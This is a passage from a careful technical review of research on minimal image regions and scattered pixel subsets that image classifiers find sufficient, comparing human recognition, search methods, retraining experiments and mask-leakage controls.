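Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found the same pattern when they looked for patches that passed a confidence of 0.5 but contained no patch two pixels smaller that also passed. They found an average of 51.5 per picture, or 20.6 after leaving out near-duplicates one pixel apart. Confidence fell by an average of 0.64 between each patch and the best smaller patch inside it. Ullman and colleagues had found an average of 15.1 minimal crops per picture for human viewers.

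Fonaryov and Lindenbaum then ran their networks on the human minimal crops of an aeroplane and a bird. The average drop was only 0.11, even though they used the largest drop across patch sizes for each crop. The same kind of network therefore has a sharp drop on its own minimal crops but a small one on crops chosen by people's responses. This supports Funke and colleagues more directly than their own three pictures do, although it rests on only two pictures. Some of the sharpness may also come from the design, because the larger and smaller patches were given to separately trained networks, which could disagree for reasons unrelated to the lost pixels.

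Together, these studies suggest that sharp drops in recognition are not unique to human vision. But Srivastava and colleagues' networks differed from people in sensitivity as well as in the features they used, since they misclassified images after cuts that hardly affected people.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum judge their smallest patches to be usually unrecognisable to humans, though they did not test this on viewers. They attribute this to the short list of classes. To pick "automobile" out of ten options, a network needs only something that the other nine classes lack, whereas viewers in the human study could name any object. The network's task is easier, so it may require less of the image.

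### Minimal images that people can usually name

The clearest evidence on what people recognise comes from Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020), in *Laconic Image Classification*. They measured the information in a picture by its file size in PNG, a lossless compression format. This let them compare three ways of reducing a picture: using fewer colours, lowering the resolution and cropping. They also tried all three together.

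They took 300 ImageNet photographs, 15 from each of 20 broad classes such as bear, insect and vehicle, and reduced them for four networks: SqueezeNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and SeNetResNet50. A classification counted as correct if the network's answer belonged to the right broad class. When cropping, they covered the removed part with a neutral colour instead of enlarging what remained, because this allowed smaller images. The search could pass only through images that the network classified correctly, so it could not end on a nearly blank picture that got the right label by luck.

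SeNetResNet50, the most accurate of the four networks, needed on average 2 to 6 per cent of the original file size, depending on the type of reduction.

Carrasco and colleagues ran the search in the opposite direction for people, who started from the central pixel or a version of the picture with equally little information and added more until they could choose one of the 20 classes. Of 1,722 answers, 1,340 were correct, and each of these gave a human minimal image. People needed 54 to 59 per cent as much information as SeNetResNet50 when the pictures had fewer colours or lower resolution, but 143 per cent as much when the pictures were cropped.

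The cropping figure probably overstates how much information people need, because the crop had to grow in coarse steps from the centre of the photograph, even if the animal's head was in a corner. People also used more information when all three reductions were available than when they could reduce only colour, although they should have needed no more. Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the controls were too difficult.

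In a second experiment, new participants classified the networks' minimal images, and the networks classified everyone else's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reduction | People on the four networks' images | SeNetResNet50 on people's images | Other three networks on SeNetResNet50's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 89–92 | 42 | 37–77 |
| Resolution | 86–93 | 29 | 9–35 |
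| Crop | 76–87 | 42 | 2–4 |
| Combined | 74–85 | 35 | 1–12 |

People named the right class for 76 per cent of SeNetResNet50's smallest crops, while no other network classified more than 4 per cent of them correctly. Most of these crops were therefore recognisable to people, even though they were extremely specific to one network.

Carrasco and colleagues collected the human answers online and discarded every session with less than 75.3 per cent correct, so the overall human score could not have been low. A better indication is the control group they used to set this limit, 25 trusted participants who got 87.5 per cent right, compared with the 5 per cent expected from guessing among 20 classes. People also knew the 20 options, while the networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This makes the gap between people and networks look larger than it is, but it doesn't undermine the finding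 that people can name most of these images.

Carrasco and colleagues also cite a supporting experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which people classified photographs more accurately from segments that networks had selected than from segments that people had selected.

Differences between the two studies may explain why this result seems to contradict Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's. They reduced very different pictures. A few per cent of a detailed colour photograph can still be a decent small picture, while a 12 by 12 greyscale patch has only 144 pixels. Carrasco and colleagues' networks had learned from whole photographs, whereas Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's had learned to classify from a patch alone. Carrasco and colleagues' viewers also only had to choose from a list. Any claim about whether a network's minimal crops are recognisable should therefore state how large the crops are and what choice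 of answers the viewers had.

### Learning to simplify a picture

All these searches remove information in ways that the experimenter lays down in advance. SimpleBits, a method by Schirrmeister, Hooker and colleagues (2022), in *When less is more*, instead trains a second network to redraw each picture more simply. To measure simplicity, it uses a generative model, which assigns a probability $p_G(x)$ to any picture $x$. A likely picture takes fewer bits to encode, so for a picture with $d$ pixel values the measure is

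$$\text{bits per dimension} = \frac{-\log_2 p_G(x)}{d}$$

A black image scores very low and a busy photograph scores high. The redrawing network is optimised to lower this score while keeping the pictures useful for training a classifier. A weight sets the balance between the two aims.

The method measures usefulness partly by how well the classifier identifies the original pictures after one training step on the simplified versions. Without this check, the redrawing network could replace every frog with the same frog-like symbol, and the classifier would classify the symbols perfectly without learning anything about frogs.

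SimpleBits does not produce minimal inputs in the strict sense. It can change any pixel to any value, rather than replacing removed pixels with a fixed one, and no test confirms that simplifying the picture further would fail. It also preserves what a classifier can learn from a picture, rather than the label that a trained network gives it.

Schirrmeister and colleagues first used pictures in which they knew what was irrelevant. When they placed a handwritten digit beside a piece of clothing and the task was to identify the digit, the clothing disappeared from the simplified picture. When they overlaid digits on photographs, only faint traces of the photographs' colour remained.

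In another test, a classifier had to tell whether pictures had vertical or horizontal stripes, a feature people know well. SimpleBits kept only the tip of the vertical stripes. With two classes, the tip is enough to indicate "vertical", and its absence can indicate "horizontal". A person who saw only the tip would have little reason to think of stripes.

When ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures were strongly simplified, only some kept colour, such as green for a frog or the blue sky behind a plane. Texture remained visible in the cat and frog pictures. Accuracy fell as the pictures became simpler, more than it did for handwritten digits.

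Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the method with dataset condensation, which replaces a whole training set with a few artificial pictures per class, and accuracy stayed almost unchanged. In the condensed chest X-rays, the picture for patients with fluid around the lungs had a larger white area at the bottom of the lung than the picture for patients without it, a sign radiologists also use. The pictures for male and female patients differed in lung size. The two pictures in each pair looked very similar, and the differences were clear only in a colour-coded overlay.

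The researchers themselves judged the pictures in these examples. The measure also favours smooth images, so a tidy appearance is partly due to the generative model rather than the classifier.

A variant for networks that are already trained provides a more objective check. It shrinks all the network's learned values towards zero, then looks for a simple picture that would push them back in the same direction as the original picture does. Schirrmeister and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 pictures that a network had misclassified and used the simplified versions to guess what had gone wrong. They then edited the originals, for instance by removing some black dots, a treetop or the colour. In all six examples they show, the network's answer changed to the true class. Six selected cases can't establish how often this works, and many kinds of edit might change the answer for a picture near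 the border between two classes. But the procedure does make it possible to test whether a feature that a person thinks they recognise affects the network's answer.

### What survives when neighbouring pixels stay together

A crop keeps more neighbouring pixels together than a random scatter of the same number of pixels. A 12 by 12 crop contains 264 pairs of pixels that touch along a side, while 144 pixels scattered at random over a 32 by 32 picture would contain only about 39 such pairs on average. Edges, corners and textures all consist of differences between neighbouring pixels, so a crop can preserve a whole wheel or eye that scattering would destroy.

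Crops can show that a part people have a name for is enough for a network to classify an object. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum suggest that their networks classified some objects from a wheel, an eye or a patch of foliage. When their dataset contained both cars and trucks, a network given small patches often favoured one class and rarely predicted the other, apparently because a wheel looks the same on both. A scattered subset of pixels could hardly reveal that a network relies on wheels, because a few separate pixels from a wheel don't look like one.

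A rectangular crop can also look more meaningful to people than the part the network uses, because it includes pixels that don't affect the network's answer. If a crop contains a dog's eye surrounded by fur, a person may recognise the eye while the network responds only to the fur. The high human scores in Carrasco and colleagues' experiment show that the crops contain enough information for people, but not that people and networks rely on the same part of them. Testing this requires removing pixels from inside the crop as well.

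## Scattered pixels that networks classify with high confidence

A search that can remove single pixels from anywhere in a picture leaves much less than cropping does. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues ran backward selection on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels each. They replaced removed pixels with the dataset average and required the network to keep a probability of at least 0.99 for the class it had predicted for the whole picture. The pixels left that still meet this threshold are called a sufficient input subset. According to the main text, the average subset is less than 5 per cent of the picture, or fewer than about 51 pixels. The supplement gives averages of only 22 to 26 pixels for the individual networks.

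The remaining pixels look like a few coloured dots on a plain background. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier assigns a class with high confidence based on parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to people. Unlike overfitted networks, these networks classify new pictures well, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. Adversarial examples are also different, because someone has altered them to fool a network, whereas the dots keep their original colours.

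However, the search replaces more than 95 per cent of the picture with filler, so the probability that a network trained on whole photographs gives for the result may mean little. Carter and colleagues answer this objection by training new networks only on reduced pictures. These networks were almost as accurate as those trained on whole pictures.

The original networks were also tested on 5 per cent of the pixels in every test picture, the 51 that backward selection had removed last. They classified 92 to 95 per cent of these pictures correctly, about as many as with the whole picture. With 51 pixels chosen at random, they classified 10 per cent correctly, the same as guessing.

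The search keeps the pixels that best support the network's original prediction, whether that prediction was right or wrong, so a successful search reproduces the network's usual accuracy. The search's success on nearly every picture is therefore more informative than the high accuracy. The networks were slightly more confident on the 51 pixels than on whole pictures, by 1 to 4 percentage points on average, because the search removes pixels that count against the predicted class.

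### How much the 99 per cent depends on calibration

Networks like these are often overconfident, so predictions given a probability of 0.99 may be correct less than 99% of the time. To correct for this, Carter and colleagues divided each network's class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant using half of the test pictures, so that confidence would match accuracy more closely. Dividing the scores doesn't change which class ranks first, but it makes 0.99 harder to reach.

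| Network | Pictures reaching 0.99 | Average subset | Pictures reaching 0.99 after correction | Average subset after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 7,829 | 2.36% | 5,805 | 2.94% |
| ResNet18 | 8,596 | 2.53% | 5,934 | 3.54% |
| VGG16 | 9,048 | 2.18% | 23 | 8.26% |

Carter and colleagues call the increase in subset size slight, which is fair for the first two networks. For VGG16, the average size nearly quadrupled, but that average covers only 23 of the 10,000 test pictures, so it is weak evidence about the others. Even 8 per cent of a picture is only about 85 pixels, and the researchers found the subsets as meaningless as before. The correction used whole pictures, so it can't show how far to trust a probability of 0.99 for a picture that is almost entirely filling.

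### The test with four people

To test whether people could recognise the remaining pixels, Carter and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, ten from each class, which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99 per cent confidence. Four volunteers saw each picture with 5 per cent of its pixels, then 30 per cent, then 50 per cent, and chose one of the ten classes each time. They saw no example pictures beforehand. Because each larger set of pixels contained the smaller ones, the researchers showed all the 5 per cent pictures first, so that nobody could identify one from having seen a fuller version. They shuffled the pictures within each round.

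The volunteers classified 19.2 per cent of pictures correctly when shown 5 per cent of the pixels, 40.0 per cent when shown 30 per cent, and 68.2 per cent when shown half. Guessing would give 10 per cent. For whole pictures, the paper cites roughly 94 per cent, from a 2011 web post by Andrej Karpathy about classifying CIFAR-10 by hand. The volunteers' own score on whole pictures is unknown.

Four people are enough to show that humans classify these pictures far less accurately than the networks do. At the 5 per cent size, their scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while the gap between people and networks was more than 70 points. But four people are too few to estimate human accuracy precisely. If they were a random sample, the average for people in general could plausibly lie anywhere from just over 10 per cent to just under 30 per cent. All four also saw the same 100 pictures,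 so the 400 answers at each size are not independent.

People could score above 10 per cent without recognising any object. Carter and colleagues suspect that colour helped, since blue dots suggest an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Someone who could only narrow a picture down to those three classes would guess correctly a third of the time.

The low scores may also have more than one cause. People still got almost a third of the pictures wrong when they could see half of the pixels, which suggests that scattering the pixels makes a picture hard to read even when many are left. Carter and colleagues didn't show the volunteers 51 random pixels, or a 7 by 7 crop, which has about the same number, so it isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from the network's choice of pixels, how much from their small number, and how much from their being scattered. In the experiment by Carrasco and colleagues,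 people could name most of the smallest crops that networks classified, but those crops came from detailed photographs and kept neighbouring pixels together.

The volunteers' pictures came from earlier versions of the three networks, written in different software. Carter and colleagues report that these versions behaved similarly. The volunteers also saw about twice as many pixels as the final networks' average sufficient subset contains, so the test probably overstates how well people would do on those subsets.

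Across the three sizes, a straight line based on the share of pixels kept accounts for 94 per cent of the variation in the human scores ($R^2 = 0.94$). The published averages and spreads are consistent with this figure having been calculated from twelve scores, one for each person at each size. Three sizes are too few to show where between 5 and 30 per cent people begin to recognise objects.

Carter and colleagues then use subset size as a stand-in for meaningful content when they compare ways of training networks. The correlation supports this only weakly. It shows that people do better when they see more pixels of the same picture, but a network that needs 4 per cent of a picture doesn't necessarily use more recognisable features than one that needs 2 per cent, since people might find both sets of pixels unreadable.

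### Searching photographs with a gradient

Each ImageNet photograph in the study has 89,401 pixels (299 by 299), so backward selection would take about 4 billion runs of the network per photograph. Carter and colleagues therefore used their faster gradient search, which they call Batched Gradient SIS.

The mask $M$ has a 0 for every visible pixel and a 1 for every masked one. If each pixel value $x_j$ is measured from the filling, the masked picture is $\tilde{x}$, with $\tilde{x}_j = x_j(1 - M_j)$. The search treats $M_j$ as if it could rise smoothly from 0 to 1, so that the pixel fades into the filling. For a greyscale picture, the probability $f$ of the predicted class then changes at the rate

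$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial M_j} = -x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \tilde{x}_j}$$

For a colour picture, the right-hand side is a sum over the three colour values. The estimate depends on how sensitive the network is to the pixel and on how much the pixel's value differs from the filling. A pixel that already matches the filling gets an estimate of zero.

After each backward pass, the search masks the 100 visible pixels with the highest rates, because masking them should raise the probability most or lower it least. Once the picture is blank, the search restores whole batches, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold. This takes 895 gradient passes per photograph, and a group of 32 photographs takes one to two minutes. The final set may not be 1-minimal, because some pixels in a restored batch may be unnecessary, and because the gradient measures the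 effect of a small change in one pixel, while the search masks 100 pixels completely.

At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the average subset for Inception v3 contained 9.14 per cent of the photograph's pixels. That is about 8,170 pixels, roughly as many as in eight whole CIFAR-10 pictures. People can name a CIFAR-10 picture from its 1,024 pixels because those pixels form a complete small image, so a shortage of pixels can't be the only reason the ImageNet subsets look like nonsense.

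The share of the photograph that the network needed varied widely by class. It averaged 1.1 per cent for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, and 40 per cent for "English foxhound". Three of the five classes with the largest subsets are dog breeds. ImageNet has many similar breeds, so a network probably needs more evidence to tell a foxhound from the others than to identify a hat.

The result was also weaker for a second network, ResNet50. When Carter and colleagues kept 10 per cent of each photograph's pixels, Inception v3 classified 73.9 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 77.2 per cent when they were whole. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 45.1 per cent, and reached only 68.4 per cent with 20 per cent of the pixels. Either ResNet50 needs more of each photograph, or the gradient is a worse guide to which pixels it needs.

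### Bamboo, sky and meaningless dots

In many of the ImageNet examples, the remaining pixels lie outside the labelled object. For a pizza, they follow the shape of the plate and cover parts of the table. For a giant panda, they include bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign, they are all sky.

People can recognise bamboo, but it is the wrong feature for deciding whether a picture shows a panda. A network can learn to rely on it because pandas often appear with bamboo in photographs, but the network may then fail on a panda in a bare enclosure. Carter and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which a network for detecting skin cancer relied on rulers that dermatologists had placed beside marks they already found suspicious. Once people know about a cue like this, they can predict when it will cause errors.

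Nobody can make such a prediction from the pixels left over from a CIFAR-10 image, because they don't form a part of the object or its surroundings that people can name. This leaves no obvious kind of image to test next.

Researchers cannot always tell which of these problems a subset has. Carter and colleagues could see that pixels lay on bamboo because they had the whole photograph beside the reduced one. Someone who saw only the remaining pixels might not recognise bamboo, and the network might be responding to a shade of green or to thin stripes. Showing the network pandas without bamboo, and bamboo without pandas, would help to settle this, but the paper includes no such test. It also reports no human test on ImageNet, so the description of these subsets as nonsensical rests on the researchers' judgement.

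The two problems may also need different remedies. In *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Carter suggests that it might be necessary to train networks on objects with uninformative backgrounds. This could stop a network from using bamboo or plates in the background, but it would do less about meaningless dots on the object itself.

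### How the search affects where the pixels lie

In a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the remaining pixels were concentrated along the borders. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, but their checks on CIFAR-10 suggest that the search may have produced part of the border pattern.

With ResNet20, backward selection left many pixels along the bottom border because it broke ties by a fixed rule. Carter and colleagues confirmed this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the network's outputs, which was enough to break ties but too little to hide a real difference. When they repeated the search with this noise three times on each of 1,000 pictures, the remaining pixels moved towards the centre.

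They also ran the gradient search on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, and it left many more pixels near the edges than backward selection had. They removed one pixel at a time in this experiment, so batch removal can't explain the difference. The ImageNet results come only from the gradient search, so some of the concentration of pixels at the borders of those photographs may also be due to the search method.

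Carter and colleagues reply that both searches find pixels that are enough for the network and that people can't interpret either result. This defends the claim that border pixels can be sufficient, but the centre of the same photograph might be sufficient too. In a sample of ImageNet photographs, the search often removed the most salient pixels first, which shows that the network could do without them while the rest of the picture was still there. Those pixels might still have been enough on their own.

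*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) also found that one picture can have several sufficient parts. It used several search methods to find sets of square patches that were each enough for a confident classification. On average, images had about two such sets if the sets could not share any patches, and about five if they could share one.

### Later measurements of size

Nobody appears to have repeated the human test, but later studies have measured how much of a photograph newer networks need. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, tested 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They required only that the top class stay the same, whatever its probability. They set masked pixels to zero after the usual preprocessing, which generally makes those pixels an average colour.

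The search tool ReX divides the picture into four regions, masks different combinations of them, and splits those that help preserve the label into smaller regions. It repeats this from different starting divisions and ranks the pixels by their estimated influence. Finally, it adds pixels to a blank picture in that order until the network assigns the original class again, which yields only an approximately minimal set of pixels.

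The average share of the photograph that a network needed ranged from 5 per cent for one of the ConvNeXt networks to 25 per cent for Inception-ResNet V2. EVA Giant, a network with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4 per cent. So small subsets are not limited to the older networks that Carter and colleagues studied.

Inception V3 needed 23.9 per cent of the pixels to keep the same class, more than two and a half times the figure from the gradient search, although that search had to keep a probability of 0.9, which should be harder. Part of the difference may come from the photographs, since Carter and colleagues could include only those that the network classified with at least 90 per cent confidence. The searches also differ, and any search gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set.

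Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show that the number of pixels needed depends on the search method, even when the networks and the criterion stay the same. Across three networks and three datasets, ReX needed about 4 per cent of the image on average to restore the original class. Ranking the pixels with LIME, an older tool for explaining predictions, raised the average to about 14 per cent.

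The criterion made an even larger difference. When Kelly and Chockler looked for sets that also restored the original probability and whose removal changed the label, the sets took up about 53 per cent of the image. One of their small sets was enough for ResNet50 to classify a photograph as a washbasin, but with a probability of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. In another photograph, a few pixels were enough for "ladybug", but adding 10 or 20 more (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to a young newt. Subsets like these keep the label but not much of the evidence for it. The threshold of 0.9 or 0.99 used by Carter and colleagues excludes sets with such low probabilities, but it does not necessarily exclude sets whose label would change if a few pixels were added.

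The later work by Kelly and colleagues disagrees with Carter and colleagues on two points. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ReX's pixels almost always lay inside an object that people had outlined, or at least overlapped it, while the gradient search often left pixels in the background. The two groups also disagree about subset size. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for pictures that their CIFAR-10 networks got wrong, and took this as a sign that sparse evidence leads to mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger subsets for misclassified pictures, by 2.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between networks. A wrong answer often scores only slightly higher than another class, so the network may need more pixels to keep ranking it first, but this doesn't explain why the CIFAR-10 results went the other way. Until someone applies both criteria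 to the same pictures, subset size is not a reliable sign that a network has made a mistake.

None of these later studies asked people to classify the remaining pixels. Kelly and colleagues say it is not always obvious how well such small sets would work as explanations for people, and Kelly and Chockler don't claim theirs are easier to interpret than other explanations.

There is some evidence that removing pixels in larger pieces leaves more recognisable parts of the image. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) divided photographs into regions of adjoining pixels and looked for small groups of regions that were enough for ResNet-101 to classify the photograph. In photographs that the network classified as Egyptian cats, these groups repeatedly contained an eye or an ear. However, the researchers judged the pictures themselves, and a region, like a crop, may show more than the network needs.

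## Why the remaining pixels can suffice and still look meaningless

Several things could explain why a network is nearly certain of a class when it sees only a few dozen pixels that people can't read. Photographs may contain regularities that networks learn and people don't use. Networks may respond erratically to pictures made mostly of filling, because they trained on whole photographs. The search may also find pixels that happen to work for one network and no other. More than one of these explanations can be true. Much of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the reduced pictures.

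### Training new networks on the remaining pixels

Carter and colleagues trained the new networks from scratch, with the correct labels, on CIFAR-10 training pictures reduced to the 51 pixels that remained after backward selection. They tested these networks on test pictures reduced the same way. If the pixels had suited the original network only by accident, a new network should learn nothing from them that helps it classify new pictures. For comparison, they trained other networks on 51 pixels chosen at random from each picture.

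ResNet20 scored 92.49 per cent with the selected pixels, 92.52 per cent with whole pictures and 50.25 per cent with random pixels. The selected pixels also gave similar scores to whole pictures on harder test sets. On pictures degraded by noise, blur and similar faults, the new networks scored 70.6 per cent, compared with 69.4 per cent for networks trained and tested on whole pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures collected in a similar way, the new networks scored 82.6 per cent and the whole-picture networks scored 84.0 per cent.

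Carter and colleagues conclude that the remaining pixels are real statistical patterns in the dataset, which networks can use although people see nothing in them. The random pixels support this most clearly. They are chosen without regard to what a picture shows, so their positions contain no information about its class. A score of 50 per cent, five times the rate for guessing, must therefore come from the colours of those 51 pixels, combined with where each colour appears. People presumably make little use of such sparse colour information, since the four volunteers scored only 19 per cent even on selected pixels.

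On ImageNet, the way pixels were chosen made much less difference. Carter and colleagues kept 10 per cent of the pixels in each photograph, chosen either by their gradient search or at random. A newly trained Inception v3 scored 71.4 per cent on the selected pixels and 64.5 per cent on the random ones, compared with 77.2 per cent for the original network on whole photographs. ResNet50 scored 65.7 per cent on the selected pixels and 55.7 per cent on the random ones.

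However, the high random scores on ImageNet are weaker evidence of patterns that people can't use. Ten per cent of a photograph is about 8,940 pixels. Spread evenly, they show its rough layout and colours, and someone who blurred the dots together might well recognise the subject. Carter and colleagues didn't test this.

### When the choice of pixels reveals the class

ResNet20 was 42 points more accurate on CIFAR-10 with the selected pixels than with random ones. This increase is harder to interpret because a trained network chose the pixels to support the class it had already predicted from the whole picture, so the choice itself may reveal the class.

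Suppose a program classifies photographs of cats and dogs and then reduces each one to a single pixel. It keeps the top left pixel if its answer is "cat" and the bottom right pixel if its answer is "dog". A new network trained on these pictures will soon classify as well as the program did, whatever colour the pixels are, but a person will see only a dot. The positions of the kept pixels reveal the class, which is called mask leakage.

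*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes a real case of this in L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first network receives the whole picture and selects some pixels, and the second classifies the picture from those pixels alone. With one pixel per MNIST digit, L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy, close to the 97.8 per cent of a network given whole digits. The first network was classifying the digit and encoding its answer in the pixel's position.

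Jethani and colleagues built a test for such codes, called EVAL-X, which uses a separate network trained on digits in which each pixel had an even chance of being masked. Random masks contain no code to learn, so this network has to rely on the values of the pixels it sees. It scored 11.4 per cent on the single pixels L2X selected, about the same as guessing.

They also built a selection method, REAL-X, whose classifying network trains only on random masks, so that the two networks can't develop a code. Its own classifier correctly labelled 93.8 per cent of the digits from the pixels it picked, and EVAL-X correctly labelled 86.7 per cent. Those pixels lay along the strokes or in places that distinguish one digit from another. On 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the regions picked by four methods by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank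 of 1.08, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57. Preventing the code therefore also made the selected regions more meaningful to experts, though the sample was small.

L2X has an incentive to develop a code, because training rewards its first network whenever the second gets the right answer. Backward selection has no such incentive. But Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that positions can carry the class even when nothing rewards a code. They used mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $x_S$ is the masked picture, $M$ the mask and $C$ the class, then

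$$I(x_S;C) = I(x_S;C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x_S)$$

The left side determines how accurately a new network could classify the masked pictures. The first term on the right is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known, and the second is the information from the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the masked picture is known. If the filling is easy to spot, the mask is visible in the picture, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the information from the mask. In the example of cats and dogs, with equal numbers of each and a program that is always right, the mask supplies one bit and the pixel values supply none.

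Rong and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with masks from eight methods that rank pixels by gradients. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values. Its highest accuracy across the eight methods was almost 80 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for full images. In a separate check, a small network with three convolutional layers could almost perfectly tell original pixels from removed ones that had been filled with the dataset average.

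The positions of the kept pixels can also carry meaning that people would recognise. If the pixels trace the outline of an aeroplane, the mask alone shows an aeroplane. Such outlines may account for part of the gradient methods' 80 per cent. They are less likely to play a role in the 51 pixels that backward selection keeps, since the volunteers could hardly tell what those pixels showed.

### Signs of the original network's answer

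Carter and colleagues also trained networks on pixels that a different network had selected. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each new network classified correctly. Every network was tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on.

| Pictures used for training and testing | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |
| 51 random pixels | 50.25 | 51.27 | 53.66 |
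| 51 pixels selected by ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| 51 pixels selected by ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| 51 pixels selected by VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |

Carter and colleagues read these scores as a sign that the pixels don't contain features specific to one network, since any of the three designs can learn from them. But the scores depend much more on which network selected the pixels than on which one learned from them. ResNet20 is more accurate with 51 pixels selected by ResNet18 than with whole pictures, even though a twentieth of a picture can't contain more evidence about its subject than the whole. The extra accuracy most likely comes from ResNet18, which saw the whole picture and is the better classifier. The new networks seem to recover the answer of the network that selected the pixels, including its mistakes.

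The ImageNet scores support the same conclusion. The new Inception v3 ranked the true class among its top five for 83.7 per cent of images when given selected pixels and 85.4 per cent when given random ones. We would expect this if the selected pixels mainly indicated the original network's first choice. When that choice was wrong, they would give little help in finding the true class among the next four.

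Carter and colleagues selected pixels for the class the network predicted, to keep information about the true class out of images the network misclassified. This works, but information about the predicted class can still get in, and on CIFAR-10 that class is correct more than nine times out of ten.

The colours of the kept pixels, as well as their positions, could reveal the predicted class. Suppose a network sees a ship on grey water and predicts "ship", and the search then keeps 51 bluish pixels, which are rare in the picture, because they support that class. A new network can learn that bluish dots mean "ship". The colours do come from the picture, but 51 pixels chosen from it at random would have been mostly grey. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses the term "encoding" for selections that predict the class better than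 their values seem to allow, and defines it through conditional dependence. In the ship example, someone who knows the colours of the 51 pixels still learns something about the class from knowing that the search kept those pixels.

Carter and colleagues also tested the new networks on whole pictures. When training included the usual random shifts and flips, networks trained on selected pixels scored 11 to 14 per cent, and networks trained on random pixels scored 21 to 37 per cent. The networks trained on selected pixels may have learned a code that whole pictures don't contain, but Carter and colleagues warn that whole pictures are very unlike what either group trained on. The evidence is also mixed, because without the shifts and flips VGG16 did better after training on selected pixels than on random ones.

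### The controls that would help to settle it

Repeating the experiment of Rong and colleagues with masks from backward selection would test directly for mask leakage. The experimenter would turn every kept pixel white and every removed pixel black, then train a new network on these images. If the new network reached about 90 per cent accuracy, the positions of the kept pixels alone would account for nearly all of the retrained networks' accuracy. If it stayed near 10 per cent, that would rule out leakage through positions alone as the main source.

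The second useful control, which follows EVAL-X, is to train a network on random masks and test it on the selected pixels. The training masks should keep 51 random pixels, because masking each pixel with an even chance would leave about 512 in a CIFAR-10 picture and practically never 51. Carter and colleagues had already trained such networks for their random baseline, so they would only have needed to test them on the selected pixels. A score near 90 per cent would mean that the colours identify the class in a form that a network can use without learning a code. A score near 50 per cent would mean that the selected pixels are no more informative than random ones to a network trained on random masks.

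Carter and colleagues report neither control. Rong and colleagues ran the first on masks from gradient methods. Jethani and colleagues ran the second on masks from networks trained to select pixels, so neither result settles the matter for backward selection.

Even a high score on the second control would not settle the ship example. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a text experiment in which researchers chose words by how strongly each was associated with a label, in order to encode a prediction. With ten words from each film review, the selections scored 83.7 per cent under EVAL-X, too high for the test to flag them. EVAL-X can therefore miss a code that relies on picking the most convenient evidence, although it can catch one based on positions.

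Another approach is to make the mask harder to see. Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together.

They checked whether the new filling made methods of ranking pixels easier to compare. A good method should do well whether the experimenter removes the most important pixels first or the least important ones first. With average filling and retraining, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of the eight methods (a correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, so their test, called ROAD, omits it.

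Interpolating the removed pixels, as the ROAD test does, doesn't completely remove the mask's influence. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurring a method's map of important pixels usually improved its ROAD score when the test removed those pixels, although blurring can't add any information about the network. Also, with only 51 pixels left to interpolate from, most of a CIFAR-10 picture would be guesses.

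Mask leakage can't explain why the original networks were so confident, because they trained only on whole pictures and couldn't have learned to link masks to classes. Leakage does, however, weaken retraining as evidence that this confidence is meaningful.

### Confidence in pictures that are mostly filling

A network learns how to respond to pictures like those in its training data, but nothing in training determines how it should respond to very different ones. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example from text. A language model learns to tell positive words from negative ones, and an experimenter then tests how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank token. If the token never appeared in training, the model can't have learned how to classify it, so its output will depend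 largely on its random starting values and on settings its designers chose for other reasons.

Hase and colleagues object that people take such a test to show what a network learned from its data, when it may partly show the effect of an arbitrary starting point. They don't claim the test gives a false result, since replacing part of the input certainly changed that trained network's output. Likewise, a sufficient subset of pixels really is enough for that network when the rest of the image is filled in that way, but the reason may have little to do with what it learned from photographs.

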